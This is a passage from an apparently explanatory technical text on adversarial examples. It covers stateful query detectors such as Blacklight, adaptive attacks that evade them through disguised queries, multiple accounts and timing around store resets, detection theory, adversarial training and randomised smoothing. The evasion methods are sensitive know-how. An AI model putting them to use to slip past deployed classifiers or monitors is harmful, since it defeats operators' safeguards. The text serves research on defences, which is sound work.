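4. Otherwise, the detector stores the new list for later comparisons.

Suppose a detector for the toy filter uses the two nearest queries instead of 50, skips the encoder and raises an alarm when the average distance is below a threshold of 0.3. An account has already sent (1, 1, 1) and (0.75, 1, 1). If it now sends (1, 1, 0.8), the distances are 0.2 and 0.32, so the average is 0.26 and the detector raises an alarm. An unrelated message such as (0, 1, 0) has an average distance of 1.33, so it does not trigger an alarm.

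The encoder is there because pixel distances are easy to manipulate. Rotating a picture slightly changes most of its pixels but not what it shows. Chen and colleagues trained the encoder on pairs of similar images, with codes a and b, and pairs of different images, with codes c and d, to minimise

‖a − b‖² + max(0, m² − ‖c − d‖²)

The first term pulls the codes of similar images together. The second pushes the codes of different images apart until they are at least m from each other.

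They set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary images would cause an alarm, then ran two label-based attacks on small photographs. The Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries on average and caused 288 alarms. The label-based attack of Ilyas and colleagues needed 325,200 queries and caused 6,377 alarms. Both attacks always succeeded eventually, but an attacker who lost an account at each alarm would have needed hundreds or thousands of accounts for one image.

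In both cases the detector raised one alarm for every 51 queries. This is the highest rate the design allows, because the detector needs 50 stored queries before it can check the next one, and it clears the store after each alarm. The first 50 queries from any new account therefore cannot raise an alarm.

Chen and colleagues then tried to beat their own detector by disguising each query, for example by changing its brightness. The best disguise came from a neural network trained for the purpose. The attack succeeded on 76% of images and caused 97 alarms on average, compared with 12 when the detector used pixel distances instead of the encoder.

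Google's image service then allowed 1,800 queries a minute, so one user could send 10.8 million queries in 100 hours. Storing their codes would take 5.5 gigabytes and cost only about 14 cents a month. An attacker who knew exactly when an alarm was coming could wait for the store to empty each time, but with 97 alarms and a 100-hour memory this would take more than a year.

### Comparing fingerprints across all accounts

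An attacker with many accounts can continue on a new one whenever the operator closes the last. Blacklight therefore compares each query with those from every account. Comparing one large photograph directly with a million others took Li and colleagues 23 minutes, so Blacklight compares short fingerprints instead:

1. It rounds each colour value, from 0 to 255, into bins 50 wide.
2. It writes the rounded values as one long row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values (50 for large photographs).
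3. It computes a hash of each run, mixing in a secret random value so that outsiders can't compute the same hashes.
4. It keeps the 50 hashes that come first in numerical order. These are the fingerprint.
5. It raises an alarm if the new fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any stored one.

In a row of six values, 12, 60, 71, 130, 149 and 210 fall in bins 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4. If an attacker changes every value by 3, to 15, 57, 74, 127, 152 and 213, only the fifth value moves to another bin. Two of the four runs of three consecutive values keep the same bins. In a small photograph with 3,053 runs of 20 values, moving one value to another bin changes at most 20 runs.

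Because hashes look random, the 50 that Blacklight keeps are in effect a random sample of the runs, but the same runs always give the same sample. Li and colleagues derived an upper limit on the chance of an alarm, and their measurements followed it closely. The limit is about 99.8% for two small photographs that share 70% of their runs, and about 0.1% for two that share 30%.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image-recognition tasks. Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. For four of the attacks, the first alarm came after an average of 2 to 7 queries, and Blacklight caught at least 95% of all queries. The Boundary Attack starts from a different picture and changes it slowly, so the first alarm came after 19 to 48 queries. When Blacklight rejected the queries it caught, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

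Fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images triggered false alarms. Each fingerprint takes about 1,600 bytes, so a million fit in 2 gigabytes. Searching 100,000 fingerprints took a few milliseconds.

In the same tests, the detector of Chen and colleagues caught less than 2% of attack queries, and 78% to 100% of attacks succeeded when the attacker continued from other accounts. The detector raises one alarm per 51 queries, which is just under 2%, so the comparison mostly reflects its design, which closes accounts instead of rejecting queries. If new accounts were expensive, this older design would do much better than it did in these tests.

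### The argument for stateful detection

The case for these detectors rests on four premises:

1. A search for an adversarial example has to send similar inputs.
2. The operator can measure similarity cheaply.
3. The operator can link the queries that belong to one search.
4. Honest customers rarely send similar inputs.

If all four hold, an operator can stop a search before it succeeds without troubling many customers. Later research has found problems with each.

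#### Similar inputs

Attackers can make their queries less similar to avoid detection, but this may disrupt the search. Li and colleagues tried adding noise to the queries, shifting them and rotating them, and found that either the attack failed or Blacklight detected it.

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, reached the opposite conclusion with a better adaptive attack, one designed to beat such detectors. Whenever a detector rejects a query or closes an account, it reveals something about how similar two queries may be. Their method uses this information to adjust an existing attack. They applied it to six attacks, none of which had ever succeeded against Blacklight in its original form:

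| Images | Best score-based attack | Best label-based attack |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 99% | 98% |
| Large photographs | 100% | 93% |
| Celebrity faces | 100% | 98% |

The adaptive attacks were also cheap. On small photographs, one score-based attack needed about 1,500 queries against Blacklight, compared with 900 without a detector. At the usual price of $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, Blacklight added less than a dollar to the cost of that attack and about $18 in the most expensive case. The same method also worked beyond photographs, reaching 100% success against a detector for malware on industrial devices.

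Searches now also take fewer queries, which leaves less to detect. The successful attacks by Liu and colleagues on one standard network took a median of 39 queries, so more than half of them would have fitted within the 50 free queries that the 2019 design gives each account.

Blacklight can react sooner, but it never detected a randomised version of Liu and colleagues' attack when they tested it at Blacklight's standard settings for large photographs, with a limit of 100 queries. That version succeeded on 41% to 43% of images and failed on the rest because it ran out of queries. Blacklight detected the version without randomness in about three quarters of cases, and five of the six older attacks every time.

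#### Cheap comparison

Measuring similarity properly is slow, so every practical detector uses a shortcut. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (June 2026), Lee, Fang and Chang point out that attackers can exploit this shortcut. Two images can be close by the measure the designer intended but far apart by the one the detector computes. Lee and colleagues found a simple change that has this effect on Blacklight. Adding it to the Boundary Attack let the attack evade the detector without much prior testing.

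Replacing Blacklight's fingerprints doesn't seem to be enough to stop an adaptive attack. Feng and colleagues tried two established methods for recognising copies of images in their place, one of them from Facebook, and the attack still succeeded 99% of the time against one and 96% against the other. Running Blacklight together with a second detector only lowered the best success rate on small photographs to 95%. Chen and colleagues' encoder has an advantage because the operator can keep it secret, but Feng and colleagues beat that design too, with a simpler method.

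#### Linked queries

An attacker can avoid detection by using several accounts. With six attacks, Feng and colleagues succeeded on 98% to 100% of small photographs, using an average of 2 to 21 accounts per image, including one to find out how the defence worked. Chen and colleagues had estimated that an attacker would need about a hundred accounts. The number has fallen mostly because attacks now use fewer queries. One now takes 67, little more than the free allowance of a single account.

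A store shared by all accounts removes this weakness, but it can't grow forever. Li and colleagues suggest emptying it about once a day. An attacker could stop at the first rejection and resume after the next reset. The fastest of the paper's five attacks would then take 1,092 days, though a shorter search would need fewer resets.

A shared store also compares queries from different users. If two people upload the same popular picture, the fingerprints are identical and the second upload causes an alarm. An operator could handle exact copies by repeating the earlier answer, which gives an attacker no new information. Slightly cropped or recompressed copies are harder to handle because they are hard to distinguish from an attacker's queries.

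#### Honest near-duplicates

Research collections can make a detector that looks for similar queries seem more accurate than it is, because their pictures are mostly unrelated. A security camera that points at the same car park all day sends thousands of nearly identical frames, which such a detector could mistake for an attack. Lee and colleagues tested this with 100 sequences of each kind, each containing 50 queries. The table shows how many sequences of large images each detector reported as attacks.

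| Kind of sequence | Blacklight, standard settings | Blacklight, tuned | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated photographs | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| One picture with random noise | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Frames from a fixed camera | 96 | 0 | 0 |

On small images, Blacklight wrongly flagged all 100 camera sequences as attacks. Tuning removed the false alarms for both image sizes, but Blacklight then missed 47 of 100 attacks on small images and 59 of 100 on large ones.

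When the new detector finds at least 15 similar queries, it runs a second test on how the classifier's score for the first query's label changes from one query to the next. An attacker chooses each query using earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift in one direction. Lee and colleagues expect the scores of camera frames to vary without such a pattern. The detector uses the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test, to check whether successive scores are correlated, and raises an alarm only if they are. The operator can run this test without showing customers the scores.

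Combining the two tests is sensible because it lets the similarity test be strict without rejecting every camera, but there is still little evidence for it. Real scenes also change gradually. The scores may well drift for hours as evening falls over the car park, so the perfect result on camera frames may depend on the recordings used. In a harder test, with attacks hidden among thousands of other queries, the false-positive rate for large images averaged 6% and reached 9%. The paper defines this rate in one place as the share of honest queries that the detector reports and in another as the share of reported queries that are honest. The same rate would be far worse for a busy service under the first definition.

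Lee and colleagues also report that the method of Feng and colleagues never succeeded against their similarity test within 50,000 queries. However, in their experiments the method also never succeeded against Blacklight on small photographs, where Feng and colleagues had achieved success rates of 82% and 98% with the same two underlying attacks. Lee and colleagues may therefore have run a weaker version of the method. They also did not test an attack designed to hide the drift in the scores.

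### Detection against false alarms

An operator can make any of these detectors stricter, at the price of more false alarms. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved a limit on what strictness can achieve. In their simplest model, the detector rounds every input to whole numbers and raises an alarm if two inputs round to the same result. Each honest input is supposed to have a whole number to itself, and the false-alarm rate α is the chance that random variation moves it to a different one. The attacker adds a random change with standard deviation β to an earlier input. With a single feature, the detection rate is at most

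1 − 2(1 − Φ(0.5/β)) · (1 − α)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The factor 2(1 − Φ(0.5/β)) is the chance that the attacker's change is larger than 0.5, which is enough to leave the bin when the earlier input lies at its centre.

If β is 0.5, that chance is 31.7%. An operator who tolerates a false-alarm rate of 10% can detect at most 71.4% of attack queries, and one who tolerates 0.1% can detect at most 68.3%. If the attacker doubles β to 1, the limit at 0.1% falls to 38.4%. In this example, the spread of the attacker's queries affects the detection limit much more than the operator's tolerance for false alarms does.

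A second theorem extends the result to other detectors that preserve distances between images reasonably well. Both theorems give only an upper limit. When an attacker's queries are much closer together than ordinary images, the limit is near 100%, so it rules out very little.

Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and a similar detector, PIHA, on up to a million images. At every setting, detecting more attack queries meant more false alarms, and the trade-off got worse as the queries spread out. But spreading them out also gave the attacker a less accurate gradient, so each step of the attack achieved less. The results of Feng and colleagues show that attacks can often succeed despite this loss.

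#### A thousand alarms a day

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms on a busy service. If a service receives ten million honest queries a day, a detector that wrongly flags one in 10,000 raises 1,000 false alarms a day. The 0.1% rate that Chen and colleagues chose would produce 10,000. Feng and colleagues measured a rate of 0.2% for Blacklight on about a million small images, which would mean 20,000 false alarms a day for this service. A stricter setting raised the rate to 0.9%, or 90,000 a day, and every adaptive attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

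Whether 1,000 false alarms are too many depends on how many attacks there are and how the operator responds to alarms. Suppose ten attackers each send 1,000 queries from one account, and the detector flags 95% of those queries. About 90% of the alarms would then be correct, with 9,500 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones. But the false alarms may come from nearly 1,000 customers. In that case, if the operator closed every account that caused an alarm, only about 1% of the closed accounts would belong to attackers.

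The operator could wait for a second alarm from the same account, which would exclude most innocent customers if false alarms were independent, but they aren't. If they were, and the ten million queries came from 100,000 customers who sent 100 each, about 995 customers would cause at least one false alarm a day and only about five would cause two or more. The ten attackers would still stand out. But the owner of the fixed camera causes a false alarm with almost every frame and would look like the most persistent attacker on the service.

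Li and colleagues prefer rejecting queries to closing accounts, partly because a customer hardly notices one rejected picture. This is reasonable for people who upload holiday photographs, but a camera owner would lose the service altogether. An operator could exempt such customers after checking who they are, but attackers would then have a reason to pose as camera owners.

### Simpler measures

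Operators can also make a search harder without comparing queries at all.

Rate limits slow down long searches. At 1,800 queries a minute, the Boundary Attack's 14,720 queries would take eight minutes and the other attack's 325,200 would take three hours, so that limit would stop neither. A limit of 100 queries a day would stretch the Boundary Attack to almost five months on one account, but an attacker with 148 accounts could finish in a day. A limit would have to be extremely strict to stop the newest attacks. Liu and colleagues needed only about 20 queries per picture against commercial services, and few customers would accept a service that allowed fewer.

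**Hiding or rounding scores** withholds the most useful information an attacker can get from each query. But label-based attacks have improved a great deal since the one by Ilyas and colleagues, as the table of adaptive attacks shows, so hiding scores now protects less. It also inconveniences honest customers, who may want to send uncertain cases to a person or choose their own threshold. Mail filters and moderation systems usually have no reason to show senders a score, so they lose little by hiding it.

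**Delayed decisions** make it harder for an attacker to learn what caused an alarm. Chen and colleagues suggest closing an account only when its number of queries reaches the next power of two. If no account sends more than about a million queries, there are only 21 possible moments for a closure, so the timing reveals little about the encoder. But the attacker can keep searching in the meantime and may need only half as many accounts. Delaying the answers themselves also slows most searches, but this is possible only where a short wait is acceptable, as it is for email but not for a camera at a door, which has to decide at once.

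**Randomised answers** deny the attacker a clear signal. The service could answer a suspicious query with a random label or a noisy score instead of rejecting it. Feng and colleagues discuss this as a response to their own attack but expect an attacker to recognise random answers by their distribution. They also point out that it can create errors, since someone who sends the same picture twice may get a wrong label the second time. In a malware filter, such an error could let a malicious file through. The operator could avoid this by letting the randomness change labels only from harmless to malicious, but customers who legitimately send near-duplicates would then have harmless files blocked unpredictably.

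These measures work better in combination than alone. A rate limit caps how much a stateful detector has to store, and hiding the classifier's scores forces a longer search, which is easier to detect. None of these measures changes the classifier, so an adversarial example that reaches it still works.

### Searches that leave no queries

Stateful detectors, rate limits and changes to the answers cannot reveal a search that takes place entirely on a local copy, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge of their own detector. Neither the Azure team's search nor the Edge AI team's, which queried a public version of the model, would have triggered an alarm. When the finished input reaches the deployed classifier, the detector may have no similar earlier query to match it with.

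An operator has a better chance of detecting an attack if the attacker must query the live classifier to build a copy of it. Hooda and colleagues mention that SEAT, a detector for model extraction, can force an attacker to create as many as 65 accounts to copy one model. Chen and colleagues tested an evasion attack that trained a small surrogate around each image using labels from the live classifier. It triggered an average of 82 alarms and succeeded 14% of the time. But an attacker who gets the model from an installed product, or trains a surrogate on public data, sends no queries that these detectors could examine.

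Stateful detection may still catch the results of an offline search if the attacker reuses them. A spammer who sends one altered picture to a million people produces a million matching fingerprints, but a single altered photograph presented at an identity check gives the detector no repeats to match.

These detectors also don't help against an attacker who would accept any mistake. Chen and colleagues protected a classifier of small photographs that was 92% accurate, so an attacker who sent it unrelated, unaltered pictures would expect an error after about 13 of them.

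Chen et al. and Li et al. both propose combining their detectors with a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, to defend against inputs made offline. For these inputs, the operator has to rely on how the target classifier handles each one individually.

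## Detecting single adversarial inputs and making models robust

An operator can try to stop an adversarial example made offline by detecting and rejecting it when it arrives, or by training the classifier so that small changes to an input don't alter the predicted label. Early detectors failed, and a later theorem suggests that detection is not much easier than robust classification, even though a detector only has to flag a suspicious input, not label it correctly.

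### Ten detectors from 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors that other researchers had proposed over the previous year. Some used a second neural network trained to tell adversarial images from ordinary ones. Others looked for unusual statistics in the image or in the classifier's internal values, or checked how the classifier's answer changed when they blurred the image or added randomness to its network.

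An attacker who knows nothing about the detector looks for a small change that fools the classifier. An attacker who knows about it can add a term to the search and minimise

‖x′ − x‖² + c · [ℓ(x′) + d(x′)]

Here ℓ is smallest when the classifier gives the label the attacker wants, d is zero when the detector accepts the input, and c weights these two goals against the size of the change.

The toy filter's extra rule, which flags any message with x₂ above 1.2, is a simple detector. An attacker who knows the rule raises x₂ only to 1.2 and lowers the other features by 0.27 instead of 0.25. The message then passes both checks, so the detector increases the budget the attacker needs by only about 7%.

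Carlini and Wagner found increases of a similar size. One detection method, which adds a category for adversarial examples to the classifier, caught 98.5% of the altered handwritten digits made without knowledge of the detector. When they adapted the attack to the detector, it succeeded every time, and the average Euclidean distance between the original and altered digits rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

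Another detector was based on the assumption that adversarial examples produce unusual values inside the network. But on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, 80% of the adversarial examples produced more typical values than the original photographs did.

Five of the ten detectors made the classifier no more robust, three helped slightly, and two helped only on simple images such as digits. Carlini and Wagner concluded that nobody had yet found an intrinsic property that separates adversarial images from ordinary ones.

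### From a detector to a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a more general reason for doubt than these ten failures, which could have been specific to those designs. The paper defines a detector as a classifier that can also refuse to answer. A detector is robust at distance ε around an input if it labels that input correctly and, for every other input within ε, either gives the same correct label or refuses.

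Tramèr proved that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never refuses and is robust at distance ε/2. The classifier has two steps:

1. It runs the detector on the input it receives. If the detector gives a label, the classifier returns that label.
2. If the detector refuses, the classifier searches within ε/2 of the received input for one that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that input.

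The search always finds an input that the detector accepts, because the detector accepts the original input, which lies within ε/2 of the altered one. Any other input the search finds is also within ε/2 of the altered input, and so within ε of the original. The detector gives no wrong labels within that distance, so the label must be correct.

For example, suppose a detector looks at one feature, labels values below 0.3 "fine" and values above 0.7 "bad", and refuses to label values in between. It is robust at distance 0.4 around a bad input at 0.8, because an attacker can lower the value only to 0.4, where the detector refuses. If the attacker lowers it by 0.2, to 0.6, the new classifier searches between 0.4 and 0.8 for a value the detector accepts. All such values are above 0.7, so it correctly answers "bad".

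The search in the second step can be intractable for a neural network with thousands of features, so nobody would deploy this classifier. Tramèr uses it to check whether a claim about a detector is plausible. If a paper reports a detector that is robust at distance ε, the result implies that a slow classifier robust at ε/2 exists, and readers can compare that robustness with the best classifiers known.

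Tramèr worked out what robust classifier each of 14 published detectors implied. For 12 of them, the implied classifier was far better than any that existed. One paper claimed 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for Euclidean changes up to 2.9. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs still classified correctly when an attacker may change them within a set budget. The claim implied a classifier with 75% robust accuracy for changes up to 1.45, but the best known classifier reached only 30% at that distance. Another paper claimed that its detector handled changes to handwritten digits that were larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. Most of the papers had tested only attacks that ignored the detector.

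The theorem doesn't show that robust detection is impossible. People aren't fooled by most small changes to pictures, so robust classifiers presumably can exist, and a similar construction can turn a robust classifier into a robust detector. The factor of two also favors detection. Tramèr compares a classifier that has a proven robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255 to a detector that has a proven robust accuracy of 37% at 8/255.

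It is also possible that a slow method can be much more robust than any fast one, which would make the implied classifiers less surprising. Tramèr doubts this because the supply of training data seems to limit robustness more than computing power does, but he argues from experience and has no proof. The theorem also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure of a sticker placed on part of an image, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, violates that inequality.

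### Traces of particular attacks

Tramèr's definition requires a detector to handle every possible change within the budget. An operator might accept a detector that recognises only common attack programs, since many attackers would use these unmodified.

In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) tested a detector on pictures of cats that four attacks had altered to pass as dogs. The detector breaks each image down into coarse and fine wave patterns and looks for an unusual mixture. Square Attack, for instance, leaves sharp edges that show up among the fine patterns. They trained a separate detector for each attack, using 150 of that attack's images.

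The table gives each detector's AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing would give 0.50. The other columns show how well the adversarial images withstood JPEG compression, which many websites apply to uploads.

| Attack | AUC | Lost less than 0.05 of confidence | Lost less than 0.3 of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 0.96 | 15.33% | 26.67% |
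| SimBA-DCT | 0.73 | 1.33% | 4.67% |
| SimBA | 0.63 | 2.00% | 4.00% |
| ECLIPSE | 0.50 | 18.67% | 89.33% |

SimBA is a short random-search program by Guo and colleagues, and SimBA-DCT is a version that changes wave patterns instead of single pixels. Panebianco and colleagues propose ECLIPSE, an attack that blurs its gradient estimate before each step, which makes the changes smoother. Even when trained on ECLIPSE images, the simple detector in this test did no better than chance, though a more powerful one might.

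Such a detector is therefore useful against a known program until attackers switch to another. One advantage over stateful detection is that it works the same whether the attacker searched online or on a private copy.

Compression weakens ECLIPSE's adversarial images more than the 89% success rate reported by Panebianco and colleagues suggests. They count an image as successful if compression lowers the classifier's confidence in the wrong label by less than 0.3. But the search stops as soon as that confidence passes 0.5, so a drop of 0.3 could easily restore the correct label. By the stricter measure, compression noticeably weakened more than four fifths of the images. An attacker who expects compression could allow for it in the search, as with rounding.

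### Training on adversarial examples

The alternative to detection is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues wrote as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the model's weights, S for the set of allowed changes δ, and E for the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the change that makes the loss L as large as possible. The outer minimum is the developer's problem of finding weights that keep even this worst loss small. In practice, the developer runs a few steps of projected gradient descent on each batch of training images, updates the weights using the altered images, and repeats. According to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the usual ten attack steps make each round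 of training about nine times as expensive.

Suppose the toy filter must separate spam at (1, 1, 1) from ordinary mail at (0, 1, 0). With weights (2, −1, 1) and offset −1, a max-norm change of 0.25 gets the spam through. A filter with weights (1, 0, 1) and offset −1 also labels both messages correctly, but the spammer needs a change of 0.5. Adversarial training would favour the second filter, which ignores x₂ because it is the same in both messages.

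A third message, a legitimate newsletter at (1, 2.2, 1), looks like spam except that it contains many ordinary words. The original filter scores it −0.2 and lets it through, but the robust filter scores it 1 and blocks it. A linear filter that labels all three messages correctly can withstand changes of at most about 0.27, so the developer has to choose between letting the newsletter through and keeping the extra robustness.

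### Current results and what they cost

Mądry and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 in 2017. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has since tracked progress by testing models with AutoAttack, the bundle of attacks used in the deepfake study. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 robust models on the leaderboard with normally trained models. The table shows the most robust model in each category.

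| Images | Budget | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255, max norm | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5, Euclidean | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255, max norm | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255, max norm | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

All four leading models come from the same 2024 paper, and the leaderboard had no newer model when Bunzel examined it in July 2026.

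The last column overstates how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust, because the best ordinary models also have better designs. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images for CIFAR-10 under the max norm and 8.5 points less accurate for ImageNet. Many of the CIFAR-10 comparisons use a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one.

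Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) give a rule for deciding this in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. If all errors are equally harmful and every attack on an ordinary model succeeds, a robust model may lose at most A · p in accuracy, where A is the ordinary model's accuracy and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. For example, if an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. They conclude that most companies should not build robust models.

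Their rule favors robust models because it assumes they are as accurate on attacks as on ordinary inputs. The average robust ImageNet model is 8.5 percentage points less accurate than a standard model on unaltered images and has a robust accuracy of 46.7%. It makes fewer errors overall only if more than 8.5/(8.5 + 46.7), or about 15%, of inputs are attacks.

Assuming that successful attacks and ordinary mistakes do equal harm favours ordinary models, however. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the average robust model is worth using once about one input in 550 is an attack. A photo-sorting app will probably never be attacked that often, but a bank's identity check might be.

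### Larger models and more data

Bartoldson and colleagues studied whether more computing would make models robust. They trained networks of different sizes on up to 300 million artificial images and fitted formulas to the results. Their best network reached a robust accuracy of 74% on CIFAR-10, then a record. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

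This prediction extends about nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest network trained, so the exact number means little, and better training methods could change it. The limit is 90% because the attack changed roughly a tenth of the images so much that the original label no longer fitted. In a small test, people also labelled only about 90% of the altered images correctly. To get a perfect score, a network would have to give some images labels that people would call wrong.

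*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric reason for the slow progress. The researchers started from random noise and changed it until a network was over 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. They repeated this many times to estimate the number of independent directions in which the "cat" region, the set of images the network confidently labels as cats, extends. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, they estimated about 3,060 directions out of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of one category vary in only about 20. If the "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, almost any picture is close to it, and a small change can move the picture into it.

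Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had regions with fewer dimensions, as this explanation predicts. This correlation doesn't prove that the large regions cause the weakness, since adversarial training could separately reduce the number of dimensions and improve robustness. Even the most robust networks were far from the figure for real photographs, which suggests that current training methods have closed only a small part of the gap with human vision.

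Larger models and more training data improve robustness somewhat, even without adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) tested 36 image models against coloured masks, pasted objects, blur and changes of artistic style, with no limit on how much the image could change. Attack success fell by about 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 for every tenfold increase in model size. The larger models also tended to have more training data, so the two figures partly measure the same effect.

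Zimmerli and colleagues trained a network on images covered by masks, and it generalised to new arrangements of the masks but not to new colours. Six volunteers recognised over 93% of the images at every level of masking.

The most encouraging result for operators of filters comes from *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which studies spam classifiers built on language models of different sizes. It measures how much adversarial training each needs before a gradient-guided attack succeeds less than 10% of the time. The computing required grew roughly as the model's size to a power between 0.55 and 0.66, so a model ten times as large would need about four times as much. Its original training would need ten times as much, so the defence requires less computing relative to original training as models grow. However, no model reached the 10% target after training against a weaker attack that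 inserted random text. Adversarial training seems to protect mainly against attacks about as strong as those used in the training.

### A guaranteed radius

Adversarial training comes with no guarantee, since a better attack may still find a change that works. Randomised smoothing provides one for Euclidean changes. The operator adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature, runs the classifier, repeats this many times and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change shorter than

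R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

can alter this label. Here p₁ is the probability of the most common label under noise, p₂ is that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.5 and the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The guarantee works because a slight change to the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap and the vote can't change much. For the toy filter at (1, 1, 1), noise with σ = 0.5 gives the score a standard deviation of 1.22. The filter flags 79% of the noisy copies, and the formula gives R = 0.41, exactly the Euclidean distance to the boundary found earlier. For nonlinear classifiers, the true distance may be larger than R.

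The operator has to estimate p₁ from a sample. If the classifier gives the same label to all of 1,000 noisy copies, the operator can be 99.9% confident that p₁ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. That takes 1,000 runs of the model for one input. More noise can increase the radius, but it also makes the input harder to classify.

A radius of 0.64 is also small for an image. If the change is spread evenly, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture can change by about 3/255, or three brightness levels, and each of the 150,528 numbers in a typical ImageNet input can change by less than half a level. The leaderboard's max-norm budget of 8/255 permits Euclidean changes of up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10, nearly three times the radius.

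Other methods give guarantees for the max norm directly, but the robust accuracy they guarantee has tended to be much lower than the robust accuracy measured by testing with attacks. Among the classifiers Tramèr compared, the highest guaranteed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 4/255 was 39%, while the highest measured by testing was 79%. A guarantee also covers only whether the label stays the same, so if the classifier mislabels the original file as harmless, every file within the radius gets the same wrong label.

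### Why pixel guarantees don't carry over to malware

Spammers and malware authors don't have to keep their changes small. In Lowd and Meek's attack, adding 150 ordinary words to a message changed 150 features from 0 to 1, a Euclidean distance of 12.2. When the attacker had feedback, 30 words were enough, which is a distance of 5.5. Adding one word is a distance of 1, so a robustness guarantee up to 0.64 doesn't cover it.

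Noise is also hard to interpret outside images. Raising a pixel from 65 to 66 makes it slightly brighter, but the same change to a byte in a program may turn one instruction into an unrelated one. Phishers who crop a logo or leave out a company's name make changes that are large by any pixel measure but that victims hardly notice.

A useful guarantee must match what the attacker can do. If a spammer can only add words, the operator can use a filter with no negative weights, such as the one with weights (1, 0, 1), so that adding words never lowers the score. But this filter again marks the newsletter as spam, because it can't give credit for ordinary words. The guarantee also fails if the spammer rewrites the message to remove suspicious words. Researchers could evade Chrome's phishing filter either by adding features or by removing them, so a filter with no negative weights would have stopped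 only one of their methods.

### Models that only look robust

Robust accuracy measured in a test is an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy, because it counts the inputs for which the attacks in the test found no harmful change, and a better attack might find one.

The limit can be badly wrong if the test relies on gradients. Suppose the operator changes the toy filter to output 1 for flagged inputs and 0 for all others, instead of a score. Its labels stay the same, but its gradient is now zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow and leaves the input unchanged. The filter would look perfectly robust in a test that used only such attacks, even though (0.75, 1.25, 0.75) still passes. An attacker could find that input with a surrogate or queries.

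Researchers call this gradient masking or gradient obfuscation. As Eykholt and colleagues recount, Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that most of the defences they examined relied on it without their designers realising. Some defences used operations with no useful gradient, some added randomness, and some made gradients vanish or explode. An attacker can get around the first kind by substituting a smooth approximation of the operation when computing gradients, and the second by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Defensive distillation, which the Boundary Attack defeated, also relied on gradient masking.

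Testers can look for signs of gradient masking. An attacker who has the model can do everything that an attacker with only queries can, so if random search or transfer beats the gradient attack, the gradient attack is probably not working properly. An attack with no limit on how much it can change the image should also succeed every time, since it could replace the whole image. AutoAttack combines white-box and black-box attacks, which makes masking easier to notice.

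### Attacks designed for the defence

A standard set of attacks can't cover every defence, so researchers also expect adaptive tests. RobustBench accepts results from these tests alongside its own, partly because developers might otherwise tune their models to AutoAttack. Its maintainers note that adaptive tests take a lot of time and can't be standardised.

They also depend on the tester's skill, as one of the ten detectors from 2017 shows. This detector ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and rejected inputs whose answers varied too much. Carlini and Wagner first attacked the network and the detector combined into a single function, as they had done with other detectors, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples.

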